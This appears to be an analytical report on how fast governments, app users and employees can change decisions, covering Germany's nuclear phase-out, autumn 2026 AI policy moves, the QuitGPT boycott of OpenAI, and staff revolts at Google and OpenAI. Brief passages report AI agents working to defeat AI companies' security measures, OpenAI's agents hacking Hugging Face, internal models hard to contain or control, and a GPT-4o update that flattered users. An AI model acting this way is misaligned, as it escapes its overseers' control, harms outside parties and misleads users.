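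Switzerland's government also decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power but, unlike Germany's, had no recent phase-out law to return to. Voters approved the necessary law only in May 2017. The lack of an earlier law accounts for only part of the difference in timing, because Swiss referendums add a step that Germany does not have.

Schneider surveyed 48 organizations involved in German climate and energy policy between August 2011 and October 2012, and 36 of them supported the transition. Because the survey took place after parliament had voted, it shows how broad the agreement had become, but not whether that agreement produced the law.

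The coming election probably explains why the first order took three days instead of several weeks. Long-standing opposition to nuclear power and the earlier plan better explain the law. Public opinion mattered to both, mainly because politicians expected voters to punish them. Merkel acted before pollsters could have measured much change, so a government can respond to public opinion before researchers detect any shift in it.

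### Fast responses that did not last

The NRC began allowing new reactors to load fuel again in February 1980, and in August it issued its first full-power licence since the Three Mile Island accident. It granted more than forty others over the next nine years. It also let the plant's undamaged reactor restart in 1985.

The evacuation rule lasted, but the NRC had not expected New York and Massachusetts to try to keep nearby nuclear plants from operating by refusing to take part in emergency planning. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could review a utility's own plan instead, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. It then licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire over Massachusetts's objections.

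Italy lifted its restriction on ChatGPT after four weeks, once OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In May 2020 Wisconsin's highest court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, ruling that officials had skipped the required rule-making procedure.

German courts likewise ruled the first closure order for the Biblis plant unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. According to DW, energy companies also sued over the phase-out, and nearly ten years later the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion. But the phase-out law stayed in force, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023, only a few months late, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

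A president can issue an executive order quickly because it doesn't need a vote, but for the same reason a successor can often cancel it easily. Laws usually last longer, though Merkel suspended Germany's law extending reactor lives about three months after it took effect.

### Government moves in autumn 2026

Several governments made announcements in the weeks after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, around 12 September 2026, but none of the five below directly imposed a new requirement on developers:

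| Date | Move | Days after Amodei's call | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September | California executive order | 6 | Binds state agencies |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 11 | None unless Congress passes it |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | 17 | Voluntary |
| 4 October | US federal AI task force | 22 | None over companies |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 58 | Voluntary |

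California moved first because much of the work was already done. Earlier in September, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a law to certify independent organizations that check AI models for safety risks. The legislature normally finishes its session on 31 August, so lawmakers had almost certainly passed the bill before Amodei spoke. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that the new order would speed up that law and advance an AI "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. This resembles Kingdon's account, in which a rejected proposal returns once an incident gives it a use.

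In early December, Newsom went further, planning an order that would let state agencies prepare to carry out new AI laws before legislators had passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). This could shorten the time between a vote and its enforcement, but it would not speed up the vote. Newsom had limited time to act because he was due to leave office in January.

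The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, was the most ambitious proposal. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December.

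The bill's 11-day lag is misleading. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, before both Amodei's call and the bill's introduction, so Sanders and Casar must have settled the bill's main points by then. The headline's 68% also shows that majority support can do little for a bill that the party controlling Congress does not want.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. In the accord of 29 September, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them and have a board committee review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text said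 that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump wanted it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to consult consumers, religious organizations and companies. His announcement did not promise any rules, though a task force can prepare them.

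Trump's own statements on AI shifted repeatedly. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

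International commitments were no firmer. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump soon said he saw little reason to cooperate because the United States was ahead. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

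### Whether public opinion caused these moves

Opposition to data centres had the clearest effect on government action. Trump said the executives at the White House meeting had agreed to ease it by giving local schools more money or reducing energy costs. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. In both cases the government was responding to voters' concerns, but it relied on promises from companies instead of imposing rules on them.

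Elections gave politicians another reason to hurry. The midterms were on 3 November, and Cappelletti reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Newsom and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, rushed to publish AI plans in September. Wolffe links Newsom's December plan to growing public scepticism and fear.

However, a sudden change in general attitudes probably did not cause the September moves, because polls that repeated their questions found no clear change that month. Politicians may have been responding to long-standing concern that the news now made harder to ignore. They may also have listened mainly to people inside the industry. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as background apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents working to defeat AI companies' security measures. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar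 bill.

Trump's shift in tone only loosely fits an electoral explanation. He sounded more open to guardrails around the midterms and more hostile to regulation 16 days after them. But he attached a condition to the first remark and acknowledged risks in the second, so his position may have changed less than the headlines suggest.

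## How quickly users can change a company's decision

In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense, and many people deleted ChatGPT from their phones in response. Three days later the company announced stricter wording on surveillance. The German government also took three days to suspend its nuclear policy after Fukushima, but a company can make such a change permanent without a parliamentary vote.

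App users can combine exit and voice within minutes by cancelling a subscription and posting a one-star review. Their departure helps a rival, and firms that track downloads publish the figures, so the press can report the shift within days. Managers then compare what they would lose by reversing the decision with what they might lose by keeping it, including revenue and their reputation with staff, investors and future customers.

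A small share of ChatGPT subscribers could offset OpenAI's revenue from its Pentagon contract by cancelling. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) puts the 2025 contract at up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so about 417,000 cancellations lasting a year would cost OpenAI as much as the contract could earn in that time. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million subscribers as of late February, so 417,000 is less than 1% of them.

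The calculation leaves out running costs, the value of later military contracts, and the danger of angering a government that had just cut off Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for a concession that would satisfy users and let it keep the contract.

### What makes boycotts succeed

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Yet the typical boycott hardly affects sales, King says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. People keep buying out of habit, and some boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott a fried chicken chain, were never customers.

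King argues that media attention affects whether companies give in to boycotts more than falling share prices do. The 2011 study covers 133 American boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Share prices fell by about half a percent on average when a boycott began. Companies whose shares fell further were more likely to give in, but this link became negligible once King accounted for the amount of newspaper coverage. The amount of coverage predicted concessions, while its tone made no difference.

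King found that each earlier article made investors' reaction to a new one about 0.7 points worse. The predicted reaction was slightly positive at first and turned negative only as articles accumulated. The Kellogg summary overstates this result, reporting that companies lost 0.7% of their share price for each day of national coverage.

This research is only indirect evidence that media attention matters. King measured share prices, not sales, so the study does not directly compare coverage with lost customers. It also includes only boycotts that at least one major national newspaper covered, and reporters may write more about campaigns that already look likely to win. King counted concessions over six months, so the study cannot show how many companies conceded within days.

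In a study of protests, King and Sarah Soule similarly found that press coverage affected a company's share price but the number of protesters did not, according to BYU News. This might encourage AI campaigners, whose protests have drawn small crowds.

Boycotts run by large organizations received more than ten times as much media coverage as those run by informal groups, and boycotts of large, admired companies received more than boycotts of other companies. QuitGPT, the campaign against OpenAI, was run by a loose network of online volunteers, but OpenAI was famous and the dispute was already a top news story.

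### The QuitGPT campaign, day by day

The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026 as a political and ethical protest, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The Pentagon agreement was therefore a trigger event for people who already wanted others to leave ChatGPT.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Most of the usage figures below come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the data firm Sensor Tower.

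| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | OpenAI announces the agreement late in the evening, Washington time |
| Saturday 28 February | US uninstalls of ChatGPT rise 295% from Friday; Claude reaches first place in the US App Store |
| Sunday 1 March | ChatGPT's US downloads fall 5%, after a 13% fall on Saturday |
| Monday 2 March | Claude has more US downloads than ChatGPT; that evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publishes new contract wording |
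| Tuesday 3 March | Uninstalls rise another 8%; campaigners plan to protest at OpenAI's headquarters |
| 9–15 March | Uninstalls reach their weekly peak, about three times the usual level |

OpenAI announced a concession about three days after Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported the deal, at 10:12 p.m. Washington time on Friday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

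Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January and entered the top ten for the first time on 13 February, after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*. By 22 February it had slipped out of the top 20, but it then rose to first place in less than a week.

### What the amendment changed

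The original contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios points out that the Pentagon could still use the system on location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from commercial brokers.

The new wording prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

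Critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the added clauses. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) explains that American agencies have long claimed a legal right to collect Americans' data incidentally while spying on foreigners. The clauses also do not define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted the Pentagon would apply the word to building files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson had co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

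The amendment did not change the terms on weapons, although QuitGPT had objected to "killer robots" as well as surveillance. The contract prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards went further, because it would run the models in the cloud on its own terms, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.

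Outsiders could not check most of this, because OpenAI published only extracts. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described documents obtained through a lawsuit. They included a version of the contract dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out its whole section on oversight. Another document called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this second document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase appeared only in a draft.

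### How many people left

Average daily uninstalls of ChatGPT from 28 February to 3 March were three times their level over the previous 30 days. This is a better measure than the 295% rise from Friday to Saturday, which Lee contrasts with an average daily change of 9% over the same 30 days. The 9% figure is misleading. Uninstalls that grew by 9% a day would multiply thirteenfold in a month, but an average of daily changes can be positive even when there is no growth. For example, a number that alternates between 100 and 150 rises by 50% and falls by only 33%. Lee does not give the actual number of uninstalls, so the 295% rise does not show how many people deleted ChatGPT.

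Claude also grew from a small base. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. On Monday, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If the 60-to-1 ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude that day. In the United States, ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13% on Saturday, but part of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip, and they were down only 2% from the previous week.

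QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action by early March. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* explains that this included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. The claimed total soon rose to 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and reached four million by June. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign based its total on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data, so it may have counted some people more than once.

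ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the end of February. Even taken at face value, the claims amount to small shares of that number:

- 1.5 million / 900 million = 0.17%
- 2.5 million / 900 million = 0.28%
- 4 million / 900 million = 0.44%

If all 2.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or 2.5% of the $2 billion in monthly revenue it reported about a month later, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*. At that point OpenAI still reported 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. These figures rule out a mass departure, but they are too rounded to show whether several hundred thousand subscribers left.

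ChatGPT soon recovered its lead in new downloads. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), shows that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT returned to first place in the App Store later that month, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. But the App Store ranking reflects new downloads, not uninstalls. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March, a week or more after OpenAI's concession, so the new wording evidently did not stop people from leaving.

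ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May. Its market share fell below half for the first time in March, but the decline had begun long before the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Google's Gemini gained most. Claude's US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026. The boycott probably contributed to that rise, but Anthropic had also increased its advertising more than tenfold.

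### Whether users caused the amendment

Users were only one source of pressure that weekend. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees questioned the deal publicly. Staff at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and lawyers and journalists were finding gaps in the published wording. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered".

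Brown's explanation suggests that detailed criticism shaped the new clauses. Few of the people who deleted the app could have specified that the contract should cover data bought from brokers. The deletions may have made OpenAI act sooner, but there is no way to tell whether it would have made the same change a week later without them.

The new wording was also easy for both sides to accept. OpenAI had named mass domestic surveillance as a red line when it announced the deal, and the Pentagon denied that it intended to spy on Americans. Altman approached the Pentagon about a change. A Pentagon official told Axios that the additions proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place."

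### GPT-4o and Uber

Users had forced an even faster change at OpenAI the previous summer. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some felt they had lost a friend. The next day Altman said that paying users could have GPT-4o back.

Uber faced a boycott in January 2017. On the evening of 28 January, New York taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy airport for an hour to protest President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. Uber then announced that it had turned off surge pricing there, which many people saw as an attempt to break the strike. They were also angry that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, sat on one of Trump's advisory councils. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, promised $1 million to a civil liberties group and overtook Uber in App Store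 downloads. About 200,000 people reportedly deleted their Uber accounts, equal to roughly 0.5% of its 40 million monthly riders.

| Dispute | Concession | Lag | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 28 January 2017 | $3 million legal fund for drivers | 1 day | Its pricing system |
| | Kalanick left Trump's council | 5 days | The rest of its business |
| GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | Paying users could choose the old model again | 1 day | GPT-5 as the main model |
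| Pentagon agreement, 27 February 2026 | Stricter wording on surveillance | 3 days | The contract |

All four concessions were easy to announce, and none required the company to give up a product or an important source of income. One or two executives could approve each of them, though the Pentagon also had to accept the new contract wording. OpenAI kept and expanded its military business. In September the Pentagon gave three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and its rival Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

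The concession on GPT-4o was also temporary. OpenAI had agreed in one day to bring the model back, but it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it, and did not reverse the decision when users protested again. This time it had given two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI probably refused the second time because fewer customers cared and they had had time to adjust.

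These cases are well known partly because the companies gave in quickly. Perhaps only about a quarter of prominent boycotts win anything, and King suggests that companies may do better to wait until attention moves on. CorpComms Magazine (2021), drawing on King's work, describes a public statement as the easiest response to a boycott but warns that it can backfire if the company does not act on it.

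### Whether user pressure favours safety

User pressure can push a company towards caution or away from it. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In August, users demanded the return of GPT-4o, which many of them liked for its warmth. Later that month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's dependence on it. The users who wanted the model back may have had good reasons, but its risks to other people were not their main concern.

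The QuitGPT campaign came closer to rewarding caution. Anthropic had risked a government contract to keep two restrictions, and its revenue from app subscriptions rose 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day. Other companies could see that refusing a customer's demands might bring in new customers. The same may not be true of other safety decisions, since few lead to a public quarrel with the president.

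Users who left ChatGPT could still end up with another company whose AI the military used. QuitGPT recommended alternatives including Google's Gemini, but the Pentagon also reached an agreement with Google to use its AI on classified networks. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after the government had banned it. A user who objected to all military use would have had to choose one of the smaller services on QuitGPT's list.

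Users who switch from one AI developer to another can press the first to change a particular policy, but they do little to slow AI development as a whole, because their money helps the second build stronger models. Users are also most likely to react to changes they can see. They noticed within hours that GPT-4o had disappeared from ChatGPT's menu, but few would notice if a company shortened its safety tests.

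## How quickly employees can change a company's decision

If an AI company shortened its safety tests, the employees who run them would know at once. Employees may also hear of a decision before the public does. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that an OpenAI executive previewed a company blog post for employees on 1 June 2026.

Employees are also few enough to coordinate. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's 770 staff signed the same letter within about a day, which ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could not have done.

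Experienced researchers are expensive to replace. They know things about unfinished work that nobody has written down, and they may take that knowledge to a competitor. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more.

In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit gives employees' voice its force. If n employees sign a letter, each has a probability p of leaving if the company refuses, and each costs c to replace, then the expected cost of refusing is

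n × p × c.

Suppose 600 employees sign a letter and each would cost $2 million to replace. If each has a 1% chance of leaving when the company refuses their demand, refusing costs an average of $12 million. If the chance is 50%, it costs an average of $600 million. A company with a $100 million contract at stake would probably ignore the letter in the first case and give in to it in the second, even though the number of signatures is the same. This estimate leaves out bad publicity and the effect on employees who stay.

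### What weakens employees

AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares, delivered in instalments, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the remaining shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than several years' salary. Employees who already have their shares can also lose money if they persuade the company to turn down business or slow its research.

Confidentiality terms can stop people from explaining their objections in public. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized within days, and the company soon released former staff from the agreements. The next month, thirteen people, mostly former OpenAI employees, alleged in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against staff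 who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

A company can also dismiss people who object, which may discourage others from objecting. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (1 October 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had removed safety experts. A campaigner contrasted the alleged dismissals with Altman's calls for slower development.

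AI may also make researchers easier to do without. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Staff lose more leverage if AI can work unsupervised. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and half the researchers quit. Output falls by only 10% if the AI can carry on alone, but could fall by half if people must check everything it produces. In a fast takeoff, a company might stop needing those checks within months, so a threat to quit would probably be more effective early on.

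### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They feared the technology could help the military aim drone strikes.

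The total later passed 4,000 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). That was just under 6% of the 70,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet (Pulse, *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*). By mid-May, some staff had quit in protest (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

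On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract. Her announcement came 58 days after the press reported the letter and about 12 weeks after Gizmodo's story. The existing contract ran until March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), so Google could keep working on Maven for another nine months.

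Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, describe Google's decision as an attempt to head off a staff rebellion. Bad publicity may have mattered as well. Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The two are hard to separate because much of the publicity was about the staff revolt.

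Google lost little immediate revenue by giving up Maven. Greene had reportedly told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, though the company hoped it would lead to much larger military sales. A week after her announcement, Google published principles for its use of AI, including a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned as president. On Sunday night the board appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, soon said it would hire Altman and Brockman.

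On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports about 500 signatures at the outset and more than 700 by that afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives a total of 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalled that so many people tried to sign that Google Docs briefly crashed.

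The letter's signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. This wording didn't commit them to leaving, and some might have stayed. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the remaining employees also had a strong reason to sign, much as in Granovetter's model.

Even so, the board had to take the threat seriously. Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who left, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, less than two days after the letter appeared and less than five days after his dismissal. The employees did not get everything they wanted, because one of the directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a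 seat immediately.

Investors also wanted Altman back, so employees were not acting against the company's financial interests. OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let staff cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The case shows how quickly a united staff can force a change when investors agree, but not whether staff could have succeeded if investors had opposed them.

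The episode also shows that staff pressure does not necessarily favour caution. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board control so that its mission would come before profit. The board did not publicly say it had dismissed Altman over safety, so his return was not clearly a defeat for safety. But employees had shown that they could overrule the board responsible for restraining the company, and they could do so again if a future board tried to stop a dangerous project.

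### Google after Maven

Google responded differently to protests in 2024. On 16 April, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, saying they had disrupted work, and it kept the contract.

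In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise after Maven, less than seven years earlier.

In April 2026, Google employees learned that the company was close to letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 600 of them signed a letter asking CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google went ahead with a contract that allowed use for "any lawful purpose" and told staff in a memo that it was proud to work with the military.

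By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Alphabet had about 190,000 employees by then, so the signatories made up roughly 0.5% of its staff, about a tenth of the share who had opposed Maven. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and they may have made up a much larger share of the staff there.

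Former and current employees gave Nolan several reasons for this loss of influence. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Some staff did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly announced it. So employees do not always learn of decisions early, and a company that has faced one revolt can make the next one harder to start.

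Competition also weakened the employees' case. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of the Pentagon's classified systems. Google had also seen the government cut off Anthropic for refusing.

### The February letter and OpenAI's super PAC dispute

Staff had tried to prevent that outcome two months earlier. In late February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same limits, according to The Decoder. Employees of Google and OpenAI also published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

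The Decoder initially counted about 225 signatures on the open letter supporting Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

The letter did not stop either company. OpenAI made its Pentagon agreement, though three days later it tightened the wording on surveillance after the QuitGPT boycott and objections from staff. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms about two months after the letter. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's contract was even more permissive than OpenAI's and required Google to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

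Some employees did more than sign. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the agreement. Her departure embarrassed OpenAI, but a company can replace one senior employee. Staff from both companies also submitted a court filing supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

OpenAI staff had more success with a smaller demand that spring. Brockman, who was president again, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the company to clarify its links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group.

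The post may have changed little in practice. Transformer reports that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". A more concrete change, which cost OpenAI nothing, came about the end of September, roughly four months after the May meeting. Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He called the matter "so much of a distraction".

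### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

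A copy of the first day's list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost half came from Anthropic, although Google has far more employees. Nearly a quarter of the signatories did not give their names.

The statement had the support of company leaders as well as employees. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Its signatories argued that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone, so they addressed the government.

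Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement on 4 August, a week after it appeared, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But neither the White House accord in September nor the task force in October set up the international effort the signatories wanted.

OpenAI introduced new safety practices about three weeks after the statement. The company said it did so because its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Staff may still have influenced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face hack had caused "a lot of real concern" among researchers. But the hack could have prompted both the statement and the new practices, so their order does not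 show that the statement led to the practices.

### Fears about unreleased models

Concern among employees became more public in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) quoted the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to the article, companies carry on anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead. Senior staff have the most influence over a company, but they also tend to own the most shares and may believe they can do more good by staying.

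*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources were anonymous and Mills did not survey staff, the article cannot show what share of employees held either view.

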